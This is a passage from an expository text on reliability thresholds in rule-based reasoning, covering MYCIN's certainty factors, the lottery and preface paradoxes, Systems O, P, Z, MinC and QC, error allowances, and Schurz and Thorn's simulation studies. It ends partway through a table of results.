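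A narrower class is worth using only when its rate differs from that of the wider class by more than chance would explain. For women who play sports, the rule's reliability is 0.808 instead of 0.800, a difference Hämäläinen and Webb attribute to chance. The gap between smokers and non-smokers who play sports is more convincing. If smoking made no difference, a gap that large would occur in roughly one sample in 100. This is good evidence if the designer had a medical reason to check smoking, but weak evidence if a program searched hundreds of subgroups and reported the worst. If a subgroup has no records, the system has to either abstain or let the subgroup inherit the wider class's rule.

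### What is lost by cutting rules one at a time

Even with accurate estimates, a cut-off on each rule can remove evidence that would be sufficient in combination. Suppose a hypothesis has even odds, and three independent pieces of evidence each have a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that each is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Any one piece raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, shows that likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent both given the hypothesis and given its negation. All three together raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. A cut-off of 0.8 on each rule would discard all three rules, although their combined conclusion exceeds it.

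Pooling evidence can greatly increase coverage. Suppose there are three symptoms, each of which occurs in 60% of patients with a disease and 30% of those without it, and half of 1,000 patients have the disease. All three symptoms will occur in about 108 patients with the disease and 14 without it. None will occur in about 32 with it and 172 without it, so a patient with no symptoms is 84% likely not to have the disease. A system that pools the evidence and uses a threshold of 0.8 can answer about 325 of the 1,000 cases, with an error rate of 14%. If the same threshold were applied to each rule separately, the system would answer none, because the presence or absence of a single symptom doesn't make either answer 80% likely.

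Pooling is risky when the evidence is not independent. If the three pieces of evidence were one witness giving the same report three times, the correct probability would still be 0.67, but multiplying the ratios would wrongly raise it to 0.89. Heckerman warns that the necessary independence is rare in practice. The designer could replace overlapping rules with a single rule about the combination if there are enough records to estimate its reliability.

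It is therefore better to keep rules that are reliably informative and apply the threshold to their combined conclusion. Applying a threshold to each rule is safer when the system will use only one rule per case, or when nobody knows how the rules overlap.

### MYCIN's cut-off of 0.2

MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections, both pooled weak evidence and used a cut-off. Its rules linked findings, such as the shape of a bacterium, to conclusions, such as its identity. Experts gave most rules a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that measured how strongly the findings counted for or against the conclusion.

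Certainty factors are not probabilities. Heckerman emphasises that they represent changes in belief. Under the original definition, a positive certainty factor is the rise in a hypothesis's probability divided by the largest rise possible:

(P(H|E) − P(H)) / (1 − P(H)).

Under this definition, a certainty factor of 0.2 raises a probability of 0.01 to about 0.21, but a probability of 0.90 only to 0.92. The result also depends on the order of the evidence. In Heckerman's example, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.4, and two pieces of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. The probability ends at 0.41 if the positive evidence comes first and at 0.76 if the negative evidence does.

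The certainty factors reflected more than the strength of the evidence. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, experts gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* because it often causes fatal infections. A low certainty factor could also mean either that the evidence was weak or that the expert was unsure of the rule. Recording a sample size and a confidence bound would have kept these two cases distinct.

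MYCIN applied its cut-off to the conditions in a rule's premise. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that a condition normally had to have a certainty factor above 0.2, a value the developers chose by trial. The program checked the conditions in order and abandoned the rule if one failed. If all passed, it multiplied the lowest of their certainty factors by the rule's to get the certainty factor of the conclusion. For example, conditions at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 and a rule at 0.8 gave 0.48.

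The developers added the cut-off mainly to avoid wasted work. Without it, the program would have investigated a rule's other conditions even when support for the first was very weak, often by asking the doctor more questions, although the rule could have had little effect. Course notes from the University of Texas on EMYCIN, a general-purpose version of MYCIN, give the example of a rule whose first three conditions have certainty factors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.001, so there is no point in asking the user about the fourth. According to the notes, the cut-off can stop several pieces of weak support from adding up, but this did not seem to be a problem in practice.

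One reason may be that MYCIN combined all the evidence for a condition before testing the combined value. For two positive certainty factors x and y, this value was x + y(1 − x). Two rules at 0.1 gave 0.19, which failed, but three gave 0.27, which passed. Victor Yu, who developed the rules for meningitis, relied on this when he gave minor clinical signs certainty factors such as 0.05 and 0.10.

His colleague Bill Clancey objected in 1976 that such rules might not be independent. He gave the example of a set of rules for predicting rain. A 20% forecast and a cloudy sky each counted for rain at 0.1, and summer counted against it at −0.9. Together they gave −0.71, but Clancey would have said +0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain are much stronger evidence in summer, when both are unusual. He later accepted that weak rules were legitimate if their combined effect matched what an expert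 would conclude from all the findings at once.

The cut-off also exposed a flaw in how MYCIN weighed conflicting evidence. The program originally totaled the positive and negative evidence separately, then subtracted the negative total from the positive one. Eight or nine supporting rules with certainty factors between 0.4 and 0.8 could give a positive total of about 0.999. A single opposing rule at 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199, just below the cut-off. More support would not have helped, because the positive total could not exceed 1, so the result could not exceed 0.2.

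Around 1977 the developers adopted a new formula by Bill van Melle, which divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two totals. The same evidence now gave 0.199/0.2, or more than 0.99. Nearly balanced evidence still gave a low result. For example, 0.55 for and 0.5 against gave 0.1.

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact certainty factors mattered. They ran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for instance, the only positive values were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

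| Intervals in the scale | Cases in which the list of organisms changed | Cases in which the therapy changed as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even with three intervals, the therapy changed in only one of the ten cases. The developers attribute this stability partly to short chains of inference and to single rules often settling a conclusion. One drug also often works against many organisms, so a wrong identification could still lead to the right treatment. A system without that overlap would probably be more sensitive to the number of intervals.

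The experiment changed the rules' certainty factors but not the cut-off, so it does not show that 0.2 was a good choice. However, its results for the coarsest scale, which had two intervals, offer some evidence about the value of weak rules. The most common certainty factors in MYCIN were around 0.2 and 0.8, and this was the only scale that rounded 0.2 down to zero, which removed those rules' influence. Nine of the ten lists of organisms changed, but the loss of weak evidence may be only part of the reason, because the scale also rounded 0.8 up to 1.

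## Keeping track of reliability when conclusions are combined

MYCIN's developers thought its short chains of inference helped make it stable. In a longer chain, every step can pass the threshold while the final conclusion falls well below it, because each step adds its own chance of error. A system that combines conclusions therefore has to work out how reliable the result is.

### Threshold consequence

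*Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) studies threshold consequence, a form of inference in which B follows from A if P(B|A) is at least some threshold t. Threshold consequence lacks some familiar properties of deduction.

Two conclusions can each meet a reliability threshold when their conjunction does not. In deductive logic, by contrast, if B and C each follow from A, then "B and C" does too. Suppose that 90 of a company's 100 orders arrive on time and 90 arrive undamaged. If the 10 late orders and the 10 damaged ones are all different, only 80 arrive both on time and undamaged, so the conjunction falls below a threshold of 0.9 that each conclusion meets. If the late orders are also the damaged ones, 90 arrive both on time and undamaged. Égré and Ripley (2024), in *Probabilistic consequence relations*, give the general limits. If two statements have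 probabilities p and q, the probability of their conjunction is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q.

Chaining two reliable rules can produce a conclusion with probability zero. Suppose 95% of birds fly. Every penguin is a bird, so both "if penguin, then bird" and "if bird, then flies" pass a threshold of 0.9, but the probability that a penguin flies is zero. A safer chain replaces the second rule with one about birds that are penguins. In general, if P(B|A) and P(C|A and B) are both at least 0.9, then P(C|A) is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, although this lower bound is still below the threshold.

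Makinson regards combining two conclusions as much safer than applying a general rule to a special case. Applying a rule to a special case can take a probability from nearly 1 to zero in one step. For example, a bird very probably flies, but the probability drops to zero if the bird is a penguin. When two conclusions are combined, the probability that both are true falls below 1 by at most the sum of their improbabilities.

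### The lottery and preface paradoxes

Small losses of reliability can still add up to a contradiction, as in the lottery paradox, which Kyburg first presented in 1959. Suppose a system accepts any statement with a probability of at least 0.99, and a fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so the system accepts that it will lose. It accepts the same about each of the other 99 tickets. It also accepts that one ticket will win, which is certain. If the system may join any statements it accepts, it will conclude that every ticket will lose, which has a probability of zero and contradicts its acceptance that one will win.

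The probability that all the given tickets lose falls steadily as the system adds tickets. It is 0.98 for two tickets, 0.90 for ten and 0.50 for fifty. A higher threshold t only requires a larger lottery, with at least 1/(1 − t) tickets, rounded up. A threshold of 0.999 requires 1,000 tickets.

Makinson noticed a similar puzzle, the preface paradox, in a mathematics textbook. Its author presumably believed each statement in the book, but admitted in the preface that some errors must remain. Makinson's version has no numbers, but we can add some. Suppose a book makes 500 statements, each with a probability of 0.99, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one statement is false is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. With a threshold of 0.99, the author should accept every statement and also accept that at least one of them is false.

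The philosopher John Pollock blamed the lottery paradox on the dependence between tickets, since each ticket that loses makes the others likelier to win. But the statements in this book are independent, and Kyburg notes that the paradox also arises in many real lotteries whose tickets are independent. He adds that in science, people can be confident that any one measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally confident that a thousand or so measurements will include one that isn't. Often they have no way to tell which measurement to discard.

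### Giving up conjunction or consistency

Kyburg drops the assumption that a system may combine any statements it accepts into a conjunction, so he would assert each part of some conjunctions while abstaining on the whole. If asked whether ticket 1 will win, he would answer "no", and he would answer the same for ticket 2. If asked whether both tickets will lose, he would say that he doesn't know and give the probability.

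The statements Kyburg accepts are jointly inconsistent, but he argues that this does little harm. Someone who uses a threshold never accepts an outright contradiction, such as "it is raining and it is not raining", because its probability is zero. Anything that follows from a single accepted statement also meets the threshold, since it must be at least as probable as that statement. If each premise has at most a 0.01 probability of being false, it takes at least 100 premises to derive a contradiction.

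*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* warns that a system without conjunction may depend on merely syntactic features of a problem. For example, "the pump works" and "the valve works" might each pass the threshold at 0.99, while "the pump and the valve work" fails at 0.98. What the system accepts would then depend on whether an engineer had entered one statement or two. A complete ban on conjunction would also rule out most useful arguments, because they need more than one premise.

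Makinson would allow some conjunction and tolerate some inconsistency. He suggests keeping an inconsistent set of beliefs when the conflict arises only from a large number of them and removing it would lose a lot or take a lot of time. A writer could delete the admission of error from the preface, but experience suggests that the admission is true. Cutting every doubtful statement would leave a very thin book. Rechecking everything is sensible up to a point, but each further check takes time and finds fewer errors. If only two or three statements conflict, however, the writer should find out which is wrong.

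In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a system that tolerates one could end up proving any statement. Makinson answers this objection by treating conjunction as a "lossy" rule, like image compression that discards some detail. Using the rule a few times does little damage if the premises are reliable enough, but the risk is manageable only if the system keeps track of the losses. Makinson also concedes that any line between a small and a large number of beliefs is partly arbitrary.

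### Keeping both conjunction and consistency

Other responses restrict what a system accepts so that it can safely combine all its conclusions. *Possible World Partition Sequences* (Teng, 1996) describes a method that accepts one statement at a time and calculates each later probability as if the statements already accepted were true. With a threshold of 0.95 and 100 tickets, the system would first accept that ticket 1 loses, then that ticket 2 loses, and continue until 19 tickets were left. It would stop there because the chance that the next one loses is 18/19, just under 0.95. It would then have accepted that 81 particular tickets all lose. Those beliefs are consistent, but the probability that they are all true is only 0.19. Starting with different tickets would have produced different beliefs.

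The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb instead requires a belief to be highly probable and not easily made improbable by new information. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, calls a proposition stable if its probability would stay above a threshold after a person learned anything compatible with it. Under Leitgeb's stability rule, a person believes the strongest stable proposition and whatever follows from it. When the threshold is 0.5, a proposition is stable if each possibility it allows is more probable than all the possibilities it excludes put together. In the 100-ticket lottery, "Ticket 1 loses" fails this test because it allows ticket 2 to win, which is no more probable than the excluded possibility that ticket 1 wins. The person therefore believes that some ticket will win and abstains about each ticket.

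These beliefs can be safely combined because their conjunction is also stable. But tracking irrelevant details can make a belief unstable. Suppose a patient has an infection with probability 0.9. On its own, "the patient has an infection" is stable. Now suppose the system also tracks an unrelated raffle in which one of ten tickets, each equally likely, will win. The probability that the patient has an infection and ticket 1 wins is 0.09, which is less than the 0.10 probability of no infection. The conclusion that the patient has an infection is no longer stable, so the system abstains. Yet it would reach that conclusion if it learned the raffle result, whichever ticket won. Mierzewski shows that the stability rule supports only very weak forms of reasoning by cases, so failures of this kind result from the rule itself.

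Leitgeb later allowed people to base their beliefs on any stable proposition, not only the strongest. This makes his theory compatible with AGM, a standard account of belief revision in which people keep their existing beliefs and add any new information that is consistent with them. But the probability required for belief may then have to change as evidence arrives. Mierzewski sees no clear reason for that change unless one already accepts AGM.

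Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, identify a problem with thresholds that arises even in a small lottery. Suppose ticket 1 has a 1/2 chance of winning and tickets 2 and 3 have a 1/4 chance each. With a threshold of 0.75, a system accepts that tickets 2 and 3 will both lose, and infers that ticket 1 will win. It then learns that ticket 3 is no longer in the lottery. This raises ticket 1's chance of winning to 2/3, but the system stops believing that ticket 1 will win, because the chance that ticket 2 loses has dropped to 2/3, below the threshold. Lin and Kelly show that using different thresholds for different statements leads either to abandoning a belief after receiving evidence for it or to a failure of reasoning by cases, provided there are at least three tickets and all the thresholds are below 1.

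Lin and Kelly propose comparing each answer with the most likely one. For example, a system might rule out every answer that is less than a third as probable as the most likely answer. In the three-ticket lottery, tickets 2 and 3 are each half as probable as ticket 1, so the system rules out nothing. Learning that some answers are false doesn't change the odds between the others. The system can therefore store which answers are much more probable than which others, and use only that ordering to revise its beliefs. It will reach the same conclusions as a system that updates every probability and then applies the rule again. Lin and Kelly call this tracking conditioning, where conditioning means updating probabilities on new evidence.

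Lin and Kelly have to reject AGM to achieve this. In their example, at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. The probabilities are 0.60 for Nogot, 0.22 for Havit and 0.18 for neither. "Neither" is less than a third as probable as "Nogot", so the system concludes that one of the friends owns a Ford. If it then learns that Nogot doesn't, the probabilities become 0.55 for Havit and 0.45 for neither, and the system withdraws its conclusion. The new information was consistent with the system's beliefs, so AGM would require it to keep the conclusion and infer that Havit owns a Ford. Lin and Kelly reasonably prefer to withdraw the conclusion, because it rested mainly on the evidence about Nogot.

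A more serious objection is that the odds rule can lead to very improbable conclusions. Suppose one person holds 4 of 100 lottery tickets and 96 other people hold one each. Each of the others is a quarter as likely to win, so the system rules them all out and concludes that the first person will win, which has a probability of only 0.04. Makinson recounts that John Venn considered a similar case in 1876 and called it an error to accept an answer merely because it is more plausible than each of the others. To guarantee that its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.9 when there are 100 possible answers, the system could rule out an answer only if it were less than 1/891 as probable as the most likely one.

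The conclusion also depends on how someone asks the question. If the only possible answers are that the first person wins or doesn't, their probabilities are 0.04 and 0.96, and the same rule leads to the opposite conclusion. Kelly and Lin (2011), in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox*, accept this dependence and prove theorems that count against requiring a rule to give the same result however the possibilities are divided. Such dependence may be tolerable in a theory of belief, but it is a poor basis for limiting errors. A designer who needs guaranteed reliability is better off with Kyburg and Makinson's approach, in which the system keeps a lower bound on each conclusion's probability.

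### System O

Some inferences do not reduce this bound at all. James Hawthorne developed System O, a set of rules under which a conclusion is always at least as probable as the weakest premise needed to reach it. Thorn and Schurz list its rules, which allow a system to:

- infer "if A, then A";
- replace a condition with a logically equivalent one;
- replace a conclusion with anything that follows from it;
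- go from "if A, then B and C" to "if A and B, then C";
- go from "if A, then C" and "if B, then C" to "if A or B, then C", provided that A and B cannot both hold;
- add a conclusion that is certain given the condition.

The fourth rule works because P(C|A and B) equals P(B and C|A) divided by P(B|A), and dividing by a number no greater than 1 never makes a probability smaller. The fifth works because the combined probability is a weighted average. For example, if a treatment works for at least 80% of children and at least 90% of adults, it works for at least 80% of all patients.

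The fifth rule can fail when the two conditions overlap. Suppose 12 patients have a fever, a cough or both. A treatment works for the 8 who have both, but not for the 2 who have only a fever or the 2 who have only a cough. It therefore works for 8 of the 10 patients with a fever (0.80) and 8 of the 10 with a cough (0.80), but the rule's conclusion covers all 12 patients, and the treatment works for only 8 of them (0.67).

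Hawthorne and Makinson conjectured in 2007 that System O contains every rule of this type that is valid for threshold consequence. Paris and Simmonds proved in *O Is Not Enough* (2009) that System O omits some of these rules and that no finite list contains them all, but they found an infinite list that does.

Makinson gives one of the simplest valid rules that System O lacks. It applies to three conditions, no two of which can hold together, such as being a cat, a dog or a rabbit. If a vaccine works in at least 90% of the cats and dogs taken together, at least 90% of the cats and rabbits, and at least 90% of the dogs and rabbits, then it works in at least 90% of all three groups taken together. Adding up the three pairs counts every animal and every failure twice. The failures are at most 10% of that total, and halving both counts leaves the rate unchanged. A program that uses only System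 O's rules will never overstate a reliability by following them, but it will sometimes abstain when a valid argument was available.

### System P and the improbability sum

Adding unrestricted conjunction to System O gives System P. This addition also makes it possible to combine overlapping conditions and to chain rules in the safer way, inferring "if A, then C" from "if A, then B" and "if A and B, then C". Ernest Adams proved that the improbability of a conclusion in System P is never more than the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. If P(B|A) is at least 0.8 and P(C|A and B) is at least 0.9, the premises' improbabilities are at most 0.2 and 0.1. The conclusion's improbability is therefore at most 0.3, so P(C|A) is at least 0.7.

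Multiplication gives a slightly better bound in this case. P(C|A) is at least P(B and C|A), which equals P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) and is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. This doesn't assume independence, because the second probability is already conditional on B. The sum rule is simpler and covers every inference in System P, but it often understates what the premises guarantee. *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* studies how the exact bounds change under each inference rule. The table compares the sum rule's bounds with the exact ones for premises with probabilities of at least 0.8 and 0.9, in that order.

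| Premises | Conclusion | Bound from the sum | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then B; if A, then C | If A, then B and C | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| If A, then B; if A and B, then C | If A, then C | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| If A, then C; if B, then C | If A or B, then C | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| If A, then B; if A, then C | If A and B, then C | 0.70 | 0.875 |

The exact calculation does not help with conjunction, because B and C may never fail together. Multiplying the two probabilities to get 0.72 is justified only if B and C are independent given A, or if there is other evidence that their failures overlap.

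Kyburg remarks that assuming independence gains little, which is true for two premises with probability 0.99. Their conjunction has a probability of 0.9801 if they are independent and at least 0.98 without that assumption. For 100 such premises, independence gives 0.37, but the guaranteed minimum is zero. The lottery is the worst case for conjunction because only one ticket can win, so no two premises of the form "this ticket will lose" can be false together. The probability that k given tickets all lose therefore equals the sum rule's lower bound.

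Adams and Pearl also studied rules whose probabilities can be as close to 1 as desired. Any fixed number of premises can then support a conclusion as reliable as desired, so conjunction is always valid. Makinson objects that this removes all restrictions on conjunction and brings back the lottery paradox. For rules with a reliability of 0.9 or 0.99, a system has to keep track of the actual probabilities.

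Bourne and Parsons, in *Propagating probabilities in System P*, show how to keep track of reliability through a whole argument. Their example gives each rule an improbability. If Linda goes to a party, it is normally great (0.01), and she normally brings her boyfriend Steve, a mime artist (0.10). If they both go, normally everyone watches Steve and the party is not noisy (0.05). Great parties are normally noisy (0.10).

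Together, the two rules about Steve imply that if Linda comes, the party is not noisy, with an improbability of at most 0.15. Adding that the party is great raises this bound to 0.16. But few parties are both great and quiet, which suggests that Linda doesn't go to many parties. This last step uses the rule about great parties, which adds 0.10, so the probability that Linda is absent from any given party is at least 1 − 0.26 = 0.74.

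A more direct calculation gives a better bound. At most 10% of all parties are both great and quiet, but at least 84% of the parties Linda attends are both. She therefore attends at most 0.10/0.84, or about 12%, of all parties, so the probability that she is absent is at least 0.88. With a threshold of 0.80, a system that added improbabilities would abstain, while one that did this calculation would answer. A conclusion may therefore be probable enough even when a system abstains because the sum rule cannot guarantee the required reliability.

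Bourne and Parsons note that their bounds never improve as an argument gets longer, so a useful argument must be short or start from very reliable premises. Systems Z and QC permit still more inferences, but this bound is no longer guaranteed to hold for every probability distribution.

### Spending an error allowance

A designer can turn the sum rule into a procedure by giving each final conclusion an error allowance equal to one minus its reliability threshold.

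1. Set the allowance. A threshold of 0.90 gives an allowance of 0.10.
2. List the uncertain premises that the argument needs, and find an upper limit on the improbability of each.
3. Add these limits, counting each premise once.
4. State the conclusion if the total is within the allowance. Otherwise, look for a better argument or a tighter bound, and abstain if there isn't one.

Ten premises at 0.99 use up an allowance of 0.10 exactly, so they guarantee their conjunction only at 0.90. An eleventh premise at 0.99 would lower the guarantee to 0.89, and the system would have to abstain. To guarantee 0.90 with 20 equally reliable premises, the designer needs each of them at 0.995. The premises need not share the allowance equally. One premise at 0.95 uses half of it and leaves room for five others at 0.99. If one rule is hard to improve, giving it a larger share of the allowance may be easier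 than collecting more data.

Makinson offers an alternative for programs that build arguments step by step. Each premise starts with an error estimate equal to its improbability. A step with one premise leaves the estimate unchanged, a step that uses one of System O's two-premise rules takes the larger of the two estimates, and only conjunction adds them. For the treatment that works for at least 80% of children and 90% of adults, this method gives an error of at most 0.20 for all patients, whereas adding the improbabilities gives 0.30. But if an argument uses the same premise in two branches and then joins them by conjunction, Makinson's method counts that premise's improbability twice. Both methods give valid upper limits on the error, so a program can calculate both and use the smaller.

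An allowance is only as trustworthy as the improbabilities counted against it, and high reliabilities take a lot of data to establish. For a rule with no recorded exceptions, the 95% lower confidence bound reaches 0.99 only after 299 cases. If there are ten such rules and the designer wants at least a 95% chance that all ten bounds hold, the designer can apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises the requirement to 528 cases per rule without an exception.

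When an argument exceeds its allowance, the designer can look for records of how often the combined conclusion holds. Suppose ten safety checks on a machine each pass 99% of the time. Adding their improbabilities guarantees only that all ten pass at least 90% of the time. If most failures have a common cause, such as a power cut, the true figure could be close to 99%, and the designer could confirm this from a log of complete inspections. Otherwise, the system can still state the parts of the conclusion separately. If the user needs only three of the ten checks, those three are guaranteed to all pass at least 97% of the time.

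The losses that errors would cause determine how large the allowance should be. Joining two statements accepted at 0.99 lowers the largest loss worth risking for a gain of 1 unit from 99 units to 49, and joining ten lowers it to 9. Kyburg likewise says that accepting two hypotheses together suits a narrower range of stakes than accepting either alone. A system that passes its conclusions to other programs, or that filters the reasoning steps of a language model, should therefore pass on the remaining allowance too. If it reports only that each conclusion met the threshold, the next program may treat a conclusion at 0.90 as a premise at 1, with none of the allowance used.

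## Testing how much to infer beyond what is guaranteed

The improbability sum is a safe bound because it holds under every probability distribution, but a system that draws only guaranteed conclusions can infer very little. Suppose it is given that 90% of birds fly and must judge whether a male bird flies. System P permits no conclusion, because all the males could be among the 10% that don't fly. Almost every real case includes some extra detail like this, such as the bird's colour or where it lives, so the system could hardly ever use the rule.

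Knowing the size of a subgroup helps determine how reliably a rule must hold within it. If 90% of birds fly and half of all birds are male, at least 80% of male birds must fly, even if every flightless bird is male. In general, a rule with improbability i has an improbability of at most i/s in a subgroup that makes up a share s of its cases. The guarantee weakens as the subgroup gets smaller and disappears once s is no larger than i.

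The bolder option is default inheritance, in which a subgroup inherits a rule unless other rules count against it. Johnson and Parikh (2007), in *Probabilistic Conditionals Are Almost Monotonic*, prove that this is nearly always safe for large subgroups chosen at random. In their example, 95% of a class of 200,000 things have some property, and a coin toss decides whether each member belongs to the subgroup. The chance that more than 94.8% of the subgroup have the property is above 99.7%. But the categories people use aren't random. Penguins, for example, share many traits, including that they can't fly, so the rule that birds fly fails for them.

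Between 2012 and 2016, the philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn, with colleagues, used computer simulations to test how much a system should infer beyond what is guaranteed. They compared the cautious Systems O and P with three bolder ones, Z, MinC and QC.

### System Z and the penguin

In 1990, Judea Pearl proposed System Z, which sorts rules by how exceptional their conditions are. According to *Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis* (2025), it is the same as rational closure, a method that other researchers had developed independently.

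Suppose the program has four rules: birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly. For each rule, it looks for a possible case that fits the rule's condition and conclusion without breaking any of the four. A flying, winged bird that is not a penguin is such a case for the first two rules, so they form the first group. Every possible penguin breaks a rule. A penguin that isn't a bird breaks "penguins are birds", one that is a bird and flies breaks "penguins don't fly", and one that is a bird and doesn't fly breaks "birds fly". The program therefore tests the two penguin rules again without the first group. A flightless penguin that is a bird now satisfies both, so they form the second group.

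Each possible case then gets a rank. A case that breaks no rules has rank 0, one that breaks only first-group rules has rank 1, and one that breaks a second-group rule has rank 2. The system infers "if A, then B" when the lowest-ranked case of A with B ranks below the lowest-ranked case of A without B. A flying male bird can have rank 0 and a flightless one has at least rank 1, so the system infers that male birds fly. A flightless penguin can have rank 1 and a flying one has rank 2, so it infers that penguins don't fly.

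However, System Z abstains on whether penguins have wings. A flightless penguin already breaks one first-group rule, and breaking another by having no wings doesn't raise its rank. Because penguins are exceptional in one respect, they inherit none of the other properties of birds, which logicians call the drowning problem.

### Bolder systems: MinC and QC

Thorn, Eichhorn and colleagues (2015), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Inference with Default Inheritance*, define MinC, which ranks each case by adding up the penalties of all the rules it breaks, and so avoids the drowning problem. *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation* identifies the summing as the difference from System Z, which counts only the worst violation. MinC keeps the ranks as low as possible while still accepting every rule it starts with. In the penguin example, each rule about birds gets a penalty of 1 and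 each rule about penguins gets a penalty of 2.

| Kind of penguin | Rules it breaks | Rank in System Z | Rank in MinC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flightless bird with wings | Birds fly | 1 | 1 |
| Flightless bird without wings | Birds fly; birds have wings | 1 | 2 |
| Flying bird with wings | Penguins don't fly | 2 | 2 |
| Flying bird without wings | Penguins don't fly; birds have wings | 2 | 3 |

A flightless penguin now ranks lower with wings than without, so MinC concludes that penguins have wings. *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020) describes another method, System W, that reaches the same conclusion.

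It is debatable whether exceptional subgroups should inherit any of the larger group's typical properties. Thorn and colleagues argue that a ban would rule out too much, because any small subgroup is exceptional in the sense that most members of the larger group don't belong to it. Suppose a system has the rules "birds normally fly" and "birds normally aren't crows". A crow breaks the second rule, so System Z treats it as exceptional and abstains on whether it flies. Without that rule, System Z would conclude that crows fly. But a subgroup that is exceptional in one way is often exceptional in others. Penguins have wings, but they don't fly, and for a related reason they lack the light, air-filled bones typical of flying birds.

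QC, short for "quasi-classical", permits unrestricted inheritance. It treats each rule as "not A, or B" and derives whatever follows in ordinary logic. No penguin can then satisfy all four rules, so it follows both that penguins fly and that they don't.

### What the simulations measure

In each simulation, a program assigns probabilities to the 16 possible combinations of four yes-or-no variables, using 15 conditional probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. It then picks a few rules at random from those whose probability reaches a chosen minimum, and gives them to each system with their exact probabilities. A rule's condition or conclusion may join several variables, as in "if a and not b, then c", but no variable may appear twice in it. This leaves 464 possible rules, and the program checks which of them each system infers.

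Systems Z, MinC and QC have no probability bounds of their own, so the experimenters gave each conclusion the bound from the improbability sum, which can be wrong for these systems. Thorn and Schurz state a condition under which System Z's bounds are correct. In the bird example, it requires male birds to fly at least as often as birds in general. If the sexes differ at all, one of them flies less often than birds in general and doesn't meet the condition. Suppose 90% of birds fly, including 91% of males and 89% of females. Inheritance then gives both sexes a bound of 0.90, which is correct for males but one percentage point too high for females.

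There is no standard score for such bounds, so the experimenters used several. One of them, the advantage-compared-to-guessing score (ACG), is 1/3 minus the distance between the bound and the true probability. Two numbers chosen at random between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so random guessing scores zero on average. ACG penalises bounds that are too low as much as bounds that are too high, so a correct lower bound can score worse than giving no bound. For example, a lower bound of 0.6 scores −0.02 when the true probability is 0.95.

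The price-is-right score, named after the game show, equals the bound if the bound is no higher than the true probability, and zero otherwise. A system therefore has no reason to prefer a bound of zero to an overstated one. A "subtle" version, sPIR, gives an overstated bound a negative score equal to the size of the overstatement. Even a slight overstatement loses the entire positive score. If the true probability is 0.95, a bound of 0.95 scores 0.95, but a bound of 0.96 scores −0.01.

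Thorn and Schurz (2013), in *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems*, worried that ACG and sPIR were biased against QC, and added a score for the bets that a bound would lead someone to make. A bettor can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the conclusion holds, at a random price between $0 and $1, and buys it whenever the price is below the bound. If the rule's condition is false, the bet is off. For a bound r, a true probability p and a condition with probability q, the expected gain is

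q(pr − r²/2).

The average gain is largest when the asserted bound r equals the true probability p, but it stays positive until r is twice p, because many of the tickets are cheap. For example, someone who asserts a bound of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5 still makes money on average. This scoring is lenient if users of a real system will act on any conclusion with a stated reliability of 0.9.

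### Results from 5,000 imaginary worlds

*Reward versus risk in uncertain inference* (Schurz and Thorn, 2012), the first of these studies, found that System Z best balanced informative conclusions against errors. The 2015 study by Thorn and colleagues added MinC and ran 5,000 simulations at each of six minimum probabilities, with four starting rules in each run. The table gives the total number of conclusions at four of these minimums and the share of System Z's conclusions whose bounds were too high.

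| Minimum probability of starting rules | System P | System Z | MinC | QC | System Z's bounds that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 65,777 | 258,400 | 278,366 | 612,815 | 37% |
| 0.70 | 39,354 | 206,108 | 218,756 | 423,102 | 49% |
| 0.90 | 24,296 | 133,602 | 139,197 | 218,434 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 20,690 | 74,368 | 76,000 | 92,904 | 76% |

At a minimum of 0.99, System P reached about 4.1 conclusions per run, four of which were the starting rules. System Z reached about 15. Inheritance accounted for most of System Z's additions at lower minimums (three quarters at 0.50) and half at 0.99.

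System Z's ACG scores improve as its starting rules improve, although its overstatements suggest that it gets worse. The average distance between the stated bound and the true probability is 1/3 minus the mean score. In the next table, each of the last three columns covers only the conclusions that a system adds to those of the system before it.

| Minimum probability of starting rules | System P | Added by System Z | Added by MinC | Added by QC |
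|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

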